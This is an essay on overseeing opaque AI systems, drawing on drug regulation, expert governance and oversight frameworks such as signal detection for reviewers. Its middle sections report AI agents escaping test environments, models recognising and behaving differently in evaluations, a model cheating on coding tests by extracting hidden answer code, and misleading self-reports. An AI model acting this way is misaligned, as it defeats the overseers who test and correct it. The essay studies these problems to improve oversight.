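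In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (2025), Hinton says the best way to understand the situation emotionally is to think of someone with a "really cute tiger cub". He says the owner should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He puts the chance that AI will eventually take control from humans at 10% to 20%, though Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he also called this a "wild guess".

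The tiger cub is an image, not an argument, but it illustrates a weakness in the comparison with horses. A cub is safe mainly because it is small, so its owner's good experiences with it are little evidence that the adult will be safe. The image is too reassuring in one respect, because people have seen many adult tigers and know roughly how strong they get and when they stop growing, while nobody has seen the AI equivalent of an adult tiger.

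### What long experience gives a handler

A riding instructor can use advice from a century-old manual because horses have hardly changed since it was written. AI developers release new models within months of each other, and a new model may behave differently in ways its developers haven't yet found. A supplier can also replace a triage tool overnight without changing its name, which doesn't happen with a rider's horse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that current models are closer in complexity to biological systems than to conventional software, but it also stresses how quickly they improve.

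A horse's signals are also fairly reliable, which makes riding much easier. Its ears go back because it is angry, and it has little idea of what its rider would like to see. A language model signals to its user mainly in words, and developers train models partly on what people approve of. A model can therefore describe its work calmly and confidently whether or not the work went well, and some models have produced misleading reports.

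Zoo engineers know what a barrier has to withstand. The US zoo standards recommend walls and railings at least 8 feet high for adult elephants, reject electric fences as the main barrier, and warn that a mature elephant can reach 24 feet up. Those figures will still be right in ten years. Developers of AI agents have no such figures, and a new version of an agent may be able to get past restrictions that contained the old one a year earlier. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer got out of the test environments meant to contain them.

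AI models can be copied exactly and animals can't, which has both good and bad effects on control. A horse that learns to kick is a problem for one stable, but if a model picks up a bad habit in training, every copy has it, and hundreds of hospitals could have the same problem on the same day. Copying also makes models much easier to study. A developer can put a thousand identical copies through the same emergency, then change one detail and run them all again. If retraining makes a model worse, the developer can go back to the previous version. Pfungst had only one Hans to work with, and no trainer can undo a horse's bad experience. Developers can therefore gather more evidence about a model in days than a rider could gather about a horse in a lifetime, though much of that evidence may lose its value when the next version comes out.

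## A record of reliability in place of understanding

Doctors routinely prescribe drugs on the strength of test results without knowing how they work. They gave patients aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone found its mechanism, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. If a good record can justify taking a pill that nobody understands, perhaps it can also justify relying on an AI model that nobody understands. Spelled out, the argument is:

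1. Medicine uses treatments whose mechanism is unknown, or which doctors once explained wrongly.
2. Trials justify using these treatments anyway.
3. Developers and hospitals can test AI systems in the same way.
4. So a record of reliability can justify using an AI system that nobody can explain.

The history of medicine supports the first two premises well. Most of the difficulty is in the third.

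### Results before explanations

The philosopher Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) is a well-known defence of this view. People have expected experts to explain their recommendations since ancient Greece. Structural engineers can, because they know nearly everything that affects whether a bridge stands, but doctors know much less about the causes of disease. London points out that Aristotle thought people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with theory alone.

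London also argues that trusting explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though presumably each had a plausible theory behind it. A hospital that insisted on explainable AI could end up with a less accurate system and miss more diagnoses.

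One of London's own examples is awkward for his argument. Rich Caruana and colleagues worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept them alive. London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision without testing it for that purpose.

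This is a fair reply, but the researchers had spotted the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, contained a readable rule about asthma. Checking the neural network against more past patients wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those with asthma had received intensive care too. A trial of the actual decision would have exposed it, but would have put people with asthma at risk.

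Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a record can justify belief, which they call *computational reliabilism*. Suppose a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that its next dose is right if the program is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this comes from outside the algorithm:

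- Developers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model.
- They look at how well earlier systems and methods have worked.
- Experts judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation software solves the problem. Such software might highlight the parts of a photograph that led a skin-cancer classifier to its diagnosis, but the doctor can't follow how the software works either, and so needs a reason to trust it too. This objection seems right about add-on explanations, but it is weaker against models simple enough for people to read directly. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as one more sign of reliability.

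They don't think reliability settles what to do. If a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They first discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action.

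### Whether people ask too much of machines

A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, but nobody inspects the judge's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque AI hold it to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People are often wrong about their own motives, and judges sometimes settle on an outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues still want machines to give the kind of explanations people give each other, which Dennett's intentional stance describes. The woman whom the bank refused a loan would benefit from knowing that her drop in earnings counted against her, but not from seeing a list of the model's weights.

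In experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people showed signs of this double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (summarized in Young, 2022).

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument it opposes to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and that, if so, it is a mistake to want more transparency from AI. The second premise looks weaker, because courts can control judges without knowing what goes on in their minds. Lawyers can question a judge's reasoning and appeal, and a higher court can overrule the judge. Courts that use the same program may also all make the same mistake, whereas judges' mistakes differ somewhat. One could also accept the first premise and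 conclude that judges need more scrutiny.

A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against black boxes that act on their own compelling, but doesn't extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. That is sensible as long as the doctor who makes the final decision can catch the system's errors.

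### One drug before and after approval

In August 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved felbamate, sold as Felbatol, for some seizures in adults and for Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy. There was good evidence that it worked. In a trial with 73 Lennox-Gastaut patients, atonic seizures, in which the muscles suddenly go limp, fell by 34% with felbamate and 9% with a placebo. The side effects were mostly mild, such as vomiting and sleepiness. Nobody knew exactly how the drug worked, and its mechanism is still not well understood, according to StatPearls, a medical reference.

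A year later, the FDA's *Suspension of Felbatol Use Urged* (1994) reported ten cases of aplastic anaemia, an often fatal failure of the bone marrow, among people taking felbamate. That was about 50 times the expected rate. The manufacturer wrote to 240,000 doctors, recommending that they take patients off the drug unless stopping suddenly would be more dangerous.

Testing before approval had found no cases in about 1,000 patients, or roughly 4,000 according to StatPearls. This is unsurprising given how rare the disease is. The drug's label, which NDClist reproduces, gives the normal rate as 2 to 5 cases per million people a year and warns that felbamate may raise it more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase would mean one case a year for every 2,000 to 5,000 patients. Even if every patient had taken the drug for a full year, the chance of seeing no cases would have been 61% to 82% with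 1,000 patients and 14% to 45% with 4,000.

Statisticians have a simple rule for clean records like this. If $n$ patients take a drug and none is harmed, the highest risk $p$ that remains reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 patients this is 1 in 333, a far higher risk than felbamate turned out to carry. The trials could show that the drug reduced seizures, but they were much too small to rule out a rare but disastrous side effect. The danger became clear only after more than 100,000 people had taken it.

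Understanding how felbamate prevents seizures probably wouldn't have helped, because the harm was in the bone marrow. Chemists later proposed that the body turns some of the drug into a toxic compound, and that idea might eventually help doctors work out who is at risk. But reports from doctors came first, and experts had to assess even those. *Felbamate Today* describes a 1997 review of 31 reported cases, in which the reviewers quickly ruled out six.

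Felbamate stayed on the market for patients whose epilepsy is severe enough to justify the risk. Experience after approval can also loosen the rules. The FDA had long warned against giving the diabetes drug metformin to people with kidney disease, for fear of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. *Metformin, chronic nephropathy and lactic acidosis* reports that the agency relaxed this restriction in 2016, after two decades of studies found no higher rate of the condition among people taking the drug.

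### Governing people who know more

People also rely on records when they direct experts. A patient chooses a surgeon, a company's board hires a chief engineer, and a minister without scientific training takes advice on vaccines. They use track records, second opinions, incentives and the threat that the expert could be sued or lose their licence, and each works only under certain conditions.

A track record needs many outcomes that outsiders can see. Suppose 2% of patients die after a heart operation, but one surgeon loses 4%. Over 100 operations, this surgeon has two deaths or fewer nearly one time in four, and so looks no worse than average. Surgeons can also improve their figures by avoiding very sick patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that this happened after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, and that sicker patients did worse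 as a result.

A second opinion helps if the second expert is competent and likely to make different mistakes from the first. A woman with breast cancer in 1950 could have asked three surgeons about radical mastectomy and heard the same false theory from each. Pay, reputation and liability give experts a reason to use their knowledge for the client, provided that someone can tell when they haven't. In a malpractice case, that person is usually another doctor, who tells the court what a competent colleague would have done. So patients can manage without medical knowledge partly because they can call on other people who have it. Patients also know things the surgeon doesn't, such as whether a knee still hurts after surgery.

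Some of this carries over to AI. A triage tool can build a record of thousands of cases in weeks, much faster than a surgeon. A hospital can also sue the developer, though a lawsuit gives the model itself no reason to be careful. Second opinions carry over less well, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. An equivalent of the doctor who testifies is also hard to find, because nobody can yet say with confidence why a large model did what it did. Researchers are working on ways for people to check systems that know more than they do, but these aren't yet available to a hospital the way a second surgeon is.

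### Different patients and changing products

A trial supports claims only about similar cases and about the product tested. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge the first limit, noting that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Another example is a widely used model that warns of sepsis. Its developer had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but when Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, they got 0.63, not far above guessing.

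Drugs have this problem too, since trial patients are often younger or healthier than those who later take the drug. But a felbamate tablet in 1994 contained the same compound as one in 1993. An update can make an AI model's record out of date, much as Boeing's changes to MCAS left regulators judging an earlier version. A hospital can refuse updates until it has tested them, but this also delays improvements.

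General-purpose models are harder to test than a triage tool because people use them for so many things. A trial of an epilepsy drug can test it for that one use, but a chatbot's users may ask it for both legal advice and a diagnosis.

### Models that recognise tests

Some machines, unlike drugs, can behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

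Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for human judges. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that evaluation awareness had become more common and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

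There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of tests. Researchers then suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with this recognition, and it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The increase was modest, and suppressing the patterns may have had other effects. Still, the experiment is a problem for the view that test results can replace knowledge of the mechanism, because the researchers needed some of that knowledge to find out how far they could trust the results.

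### A score that depends on the marking

METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran into a different problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, by giving it over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

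GPT-5.6 Sol often got the right answer by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's result depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

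| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

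In the felbamate trial, counting seizures took little interpretation. To score GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to work out how the model had reached its answers and decide which methods were legitimate. Any cheating METR missed would have counted as skill. A careful tester can often do this by reading the model's written reasoning and the commands it ran, without understanding its weights. But the tester has to understand the task and the model's behaviour quite well before there is a record to rely on.

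METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if a future model appeared to behave much better, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether such a model has improved or learned to hide its misbehaviour, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

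### Better tests, narrower uses and monitoring

Someone who thinks reliability is enough can reply that these are faults in particular tests, and that medicine improved its tests over many decades. London wants regulators to approve AI systems for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions. His proposal requires more than one good score. Developers would test the systems on data from several places and run trials comparing them with normal care, and audits would continue after release.

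This is a strong reply for a triage tool. The tool does one job, the hospital can keep the version it tested, and a model that only estimates a few probabilities has little opportunity to cheat. For general-purpose agents, testers can fix the bugs that models exploit and build tests out of real work, which makes the tests harder to distinguish from real use. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on ordinary roads. Developers can also run far more tests than any drug company. By the rule of three, showing that a serious failure happens less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without one, which is feasible for short tasks. But the calculation assumes the test runs are a fair sample of real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, three million clean runs may be weak evidence of what it will do for customers.

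Monitoring in real use avoids that problem, but like other kinds of feedback it can't prevent the first failure, so it is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe. It also depends on people noticing the harm. Aplastic anaemia is so rare that ten cases stood out among tens of thousands of patients. If a triage tool rated older women slightly too low, the extra deaths would look like ordinary deaths of sick, elderly people unless someone compared these women with other patients.

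## What an overseer must know and be able to do

A hospital that wants to compare a triage tool's ratings of older women with its ratings of other patients has to assign someone to do it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold, one of which is knowledge.

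### Four conditions

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a worker sees a factory robot's arm swing towards a colleague and hits the stop button, but a wire behind the button has come loose. The arm still hits him, even though she knew what to do, acted at once and wanted to help. The amount of power an overseer needs depends on the job. For a tool that ranks university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

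*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide. The captain of Lion Air flight 610 seems to have lacked only this. He was alert, wanted to save the aircraft and had the switches that would have stopped MCAS, but he didn't know he needed them.

*Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out.* Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person can't help daydreaming. A daydreaming overseer also misses what is on the screen, and so soon lacks knowledge too. An overseer who sees the danger and knows which button to press, but freezes in panic, lacks only self-control.

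*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university's admissions tool may be attentive, well informed and free to change any ranking, and use this to rank applicants of colour lower. Ordinary conflicts of interest can have a milder effect. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must correct unfair rankings of job applicants but also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite extra people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it.

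According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and an effective overseer is someone who has this responsibility and fitting intentions. If they are right, a hospital blames the wrong person when it blames a nurse for missing an error she had no means of recognising.

The knowledge they ask for is mostly practical. An overseer should understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available, what each would lead to and which result would be best. Some of this may require knowledge of social norms or of the work itself, but the overseer needs to know only enough to achieve the aims of the oversight. The definition doesn't require an account of the system's internals, though explanations of its outputs may help. In a table of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, making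 the system easier to understand contributes only to epistemic access, whereas training the overseer contributes to all four conditions. Explanations alone would not fix the hospital's loose wire or the overseer's boredom.

These definitions depend heavily on the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because different jobs require different amounts of knowledge. They don't say how much any job requires. They also judge overseers by conditions that an organisation can check in advance. In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) likewise asks for fitting intentions and expertise, but it defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An overseer could meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still have little impact, for instance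 because the tool hardly ever errs. A hospital needs to look at both the conditions and the results, since results arrive too late to help it choose an overseer.

### Control across a chain of people

One person rarely has all the knowledge and power needed to control an AI system. A nurse may notice a fault that only the supplier can fix, and the fault may come from a choice an engineer made years earlier. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes conditions for the whole arrangement of people and machines. It responds to the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and scholars agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force but lacked a detailed account of what this meant. Being present is not enough for meaningful control, and neither is pushing a button by reflex when a light comes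 on, as the clerk at the bank did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapt this from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They give the example of a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It does well only because most of the wolves it learned from were standing in snow, and it labels a husky in snow as a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to recognise both animals against many backgrounds.

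The loan model that penalises applications made at three in the morning fails in a similar way, because few people at the bank would accept the hour as a reason to refuse a loan.

A system can satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody knows its mechanism. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want its responsiveness to be demonstrable, so somebody has to think of testing it on a husky in the snow, and then do so. Thinking of the test takes task understanding, to know which differences ought to matter, and running it produces behavioural understanding. The reasons that the system tracks could be those of its designers or of legislators rather than the operator's, and they could be bad reasons. A weapon that faithfully carried out a war criminal's aims could be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard such control as necessary but not sufficient for a system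 to be morally good.

The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets this as someone who understood the system and could influence it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

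Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to systems that steer aircraft apart when they come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, the default policy is for pilots to defer to the system. A pilot has no time to study it then, but he should have checked beforehand, or had others check, that it would let him do what he ought to do. If he didn't, he may be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent. If he did, but the designers failed to understand their own system properly, the responsibility may be theirs.

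Tracing therefore allows the necessary understanding to come earlier, and from someone other than the operator. Most people who use complicated machines rely on this arrangement, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. Somebody at Boeing designed the stronger version of MCAS and presumably knew what it did, so that change may well have met the tracing condition. That did not help the Lion Air captain, who needed the knowledge during the flight.

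### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

People can also lose their understanding. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, worry that people who delegate their reasoning to AI every day will produce better work while becoming less able to explain or check it. They propose a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the least understanding of the task that a person in a given role must keep for their oversight to be meaningful. Someone below the threshold can still approve the AI's work but can't judge it.

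The threshold consists of three capacities. *Verification* is the ability to find flaws in an output, such as an unsupported step or a contradiction that fluent wording hides. *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without an automated summary, when the system fails or misleads. *Boundary awareness*, in Lin and colleagues' account, includes stopping the process or passing the case to someone else.

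Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another. A doctor who relies on AI summaries of patients' records may be excellent at spotting contradictions and still send a patient home too early because the summary omitted a blood test. The summary contained no contradictions, so she needed to notice that evidence was missing. Another doctor may notice the gap but not know how to assess the patient without the summary.

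But the second doctor could telephone a colleague. Like the thermostat owner who calls a heating engineer, he would use boundary awareness to make up for what he can't do himself. Lin and colleagues seem to allow for this elsewhere, when they suggest adding a second reviewer or moving oversight to a team if one person can't meet the threshold. Their claim that the capacities can't offset each other is more convincing for a whole hospital than for each person in it. If the doctor has nobody to call, he can't treat the patient just by knowing his limits.

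Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at the threshold instead of fading gradually. They base this claim on earlier research and illustrate it with a schematic graph, but they don't measure such a collapse or locate the threshold for any job. The tests they suggest, which people take without AI help, could be more useful to a manager. For example, software engineers would diagnose a planted bug, and doctors would review patients' charts containing deliberate errors.

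### Spotting an error and rebuilding the reasoning

Reconstruction is the most demanding of the three capacities, and Lin and colleagues are not entirely consistent about it. They say in the abstract that the threshold does not require "full reasoning reconstruction", but later write that oversight depends on the human's ability to replicate the system's reasoning when the system is unavailable, contested or wrong. The most charitable reading is that overseers must be able to rebuild the main structure of the task, such as its assumptions and trade-offs, without repeating every step. For example, a software developer needn't memorise syntax but must be able to reason about how the program could fail.

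Lin and colleagues argue that an overseer who spots a wrong result must also work out which assumption failed and how to step in with the time and resources available. A vigilant overseer who can't do this may notice a failure early but still be unable to regain control.

The difficulty with this answer is that checking is often much easier than doing. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. A diner can tell that a steak is burnt without being able to cook one. Lin and colleagues reply to six other objections in an appendix, but not to this one.

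In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes a project that supports the objection. AI agents built a whole mobile app for him, and he never needed to read the programming language they used. He tested whether people could use the app for its intended purpose, looked at screenshots and sent back corrections with reasons, for instance that the text on one screen was too small because people had to read it at a glance. He admits that he could verify only whether the app served its purpose. He could read and challenge the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but checking them would have taken someone with technical knowledge, so he could presumably have missed a security hole.

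Checking is easy when the overseer can judge the result without relying on the reasoning behind it, as with the multiplication. A loan decision can't be checked this way when it is made, because nobody knows yet whether the borrower will repay. The loan officer has to weigh the reasons for and against the loan, which means repeating some of the work.

Checking can also be tedious, even for someone who has the right answers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. The experts had a sample solution, and many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with selective approaches, such as using what they knew of the AI's strengths and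 weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded.

Whether an overseer needs to reconstruct a system's reasoning also depends on what they must do after finding an error. A nurse who ignores a triage tool's recommendation and assesses the patient herself needs to know how to do triage, but not how the tool reached its answer. By contrast, someone who stops an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records has to find out which records it moved, and what it was assuming when it did so, before anyone can safely put them back.

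Requiring reconstruction is therefore reasonable when stopping the system leaves damage to repair, or when nobody can judge the result independently, but it is too much to ask of overseers in general. Even where reconstruction is necessary, the person who noticed the problem need not do it, as long as the hospital can reach someone else in time to do so.

### What would have changed the decision

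Rebuilding an agent's reasoning is easier if the agent has left a good record. Agents readily write explanations, but one meant to win approval can look just like one meant to inform. In one of Lumbroso's examples, an agent reports that it kept the newer of two conflicting versions of a file. The report is more useful to a supervisor if it adds that the older version still referred to part of a system that no longer exists. The supervisor can check this claim, and can see that if it is false, the agent should have chosen differently.

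Lumbroso, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that every consequential decision should include the condition under which it would have been different, in a form that a third party can test. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. If a decision includes no such condition and nobody can infer one, it looks the same on paper as a rubber stamp.

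Human decisions can have this problem too. In Virginia, judges who sentenced people for nonviolent felonies saw a ticked box if a risk assessment recommended an alternative punishment. Within the sentencing guidelines, they could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, whose study Lumbroso discusses, found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern showed up only in the statistics, because no judge had to record what would have changed a particular sentence. Lumbroso concedes that the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, and that people can invent reasons to justify what they have already decided.

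His preferred record lists the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, how confident the writer is and what would change the recommendation. He illustrates this with an invented decision about how a phone app should keep its users logged in. The writer of the record recommends giving each phone short-lived digital passes that it renews automatically, which suits a phone app, rather than having a server check a central list of logins at every request. The writer would reverse this choice if security reviewers insisted that cancelling a login take effect at the next request, or if the company replaced the phone app with a website.

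Lumbroso's test of such a record has two parts. First, another reader, who can be a person or a different model, gets only the record and a change to the case, and predicts whether the model will still make the same choice. If the reviewers now insist on immediate cancellation, the reader should predict a switch to the central list. If the only change is a new colour scheme for the app, the reader should predict no switch. Second, a tester runs the same version of the model again on the original instructions, once as they were and once with the change, without showing it the record, and compares its choices with the reader's prediction.

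| | The agent changes its choice | The agent keeps its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reader predicted a change | The record predicted the agent's behaviour | The stated condition may be made up, or the agent may have been right to ignore it |
| Reader predicted no change | Something missing from the record may have driven the choice | The record predicted the agent's behaviour |

A mismatch is a reason to investigate, since the agent may also have behaved erratically or lacked context it had the first time.

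The second part matters more, because a model that has learned to please its supervisors could write convincing conditions that have nothing to do with its choices. Research that Lumbroso cites has found that a model's stated reasoning can omit what led to its answer. Running the model again shows whether the record can be used to answer what-if questions about its behaviour, though it doesn't reveal what happened inside the model. The same test wouldn't work on a judge, because the judge would remember the case.

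However, an agent can pass the test with bad reasons. If a bank's agent records that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had applied at noon, and it behaves accordingly, the second reader will predict its choices perfectly. Someone who understands lending still has to recognize that the time of day is a poor reason, but with the record, that person can at least see the reason and object to it.

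Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case, and he hasn't shown that such records improve oversight. The records are also easy to fill in badly. He audited ten reversal conditions from everyday use, and all ten described the work needed to reverse the decision, such as a week of extra work, rather than what would justify reversing it.

### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

An organisation can measure how well its overseers recognise errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory distinguishes between *sensitivity* (how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs) and *response bias* (how readily they call an output an error).

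Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 10% at random will, on average, catch 5 errors and discard 95 good outputs. If a manager demands stricter checking and the reviewer starts rejecting 30% at random, the averages rise to 15 errors caught and 285 good outputs discarded. Catching three times as many errors might look impressive, but the reviewer still discards 19 good outputs for each error caught.

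A second reviewer, who knows the work, rejects 60% of the wrong outputs (her *hit rate*) and 5% of the right ones (her *false-alarm rate*). She catches 30 errors and discards about 48 good outputs, fewer than two for each error she catches.

The usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In the simplest version of the theory, right and wrong outputs each give the reviewer a range of impressions of how suspicious they look. Each range forms a bell curve of the same width, and $d'$ is the distance between their centres. Anyone who rejects at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their $d'$ is 0. The second reviewer's is about 1.9.

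The next table adds two ways she might change. In one, she becomes stricter and accepts a false-alarm rate of 20%, with the same sensitivity. In the other, she learns more about what errors look like and her $d'$ rises to 2.5, with the original false-alarm rate.

| Reviewer | $d'$ | Errors caught, out of 50 | Good outputs discarded, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10% at random | 0 | 5 | 95 |
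| Rejects 30% at random | 0 | 15 | 285 |
| Knows the work | 1.9 | 30 | 48 |
| Knows the work and is stricter | 1.9 | 43 | 190 |
| Knows the errors better | 2.5 | 40 | 48 |

Being stricter changes the threshold at which the reviewer rejects an output, while understanding improves her ability to tell errors from good outputs. If she is stricter, she catches 13 more errors but also rejects 142 more good outputs, about 11 for each extra error caught. That could be well worth it if an error might kill someone, but not if it is a spelling mistake. If she instead knows the errors better, she catches 10 more without rejecting any more good outputs. Experiments are needed to find out how far explanations and practice can produce such a gain.

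Overall accuracy is a poor guide to any of this when errors are rare. Someone who approves everything is right 950 times in 1,000, while the reviewer who catches 30 errors is right only about 932 times. Two groups of reviewers who perform equally well overall may also make different mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the way an AI system presents its advice can change how much evidence people require before they decide, and finds that experts in the subject can be affected too.

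An overseer can also be sensitive to the wrong thing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that someone who monitors a system and intervenes only in exceptions needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. An agent may do something unusual because it has found a better method, and its worst actions may look routine. Even an excellent nurse would have a $d'$ close to 0 for detecting that a system slightly underrates older women, because no single case reveals the pattern.

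To measure sensitivity, the organisation has to know which outputs were wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant errors. It would need to plant quite a few, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run will catch four or fewer out of ten about one time in six, and eight or more just as often.

Planting errors also requires agreement on what counts as an error. People can usually agree on what makes a diagnosis wrong, but agreeing on what is unfair is much harder because, as Langer and colleagues note, someone must first choose a standard. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a company that supplies software for selecting job interview candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. They ask whether the employer's overseer would be bound by the supplier's idea of fairness. An overseer who thinks the minimum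 is too low will reject selections that the supplier counts as correct, and whether those rejections count as false alarms will depend on whose standard the employer adopts.

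## Experiments on explanations, training and practice

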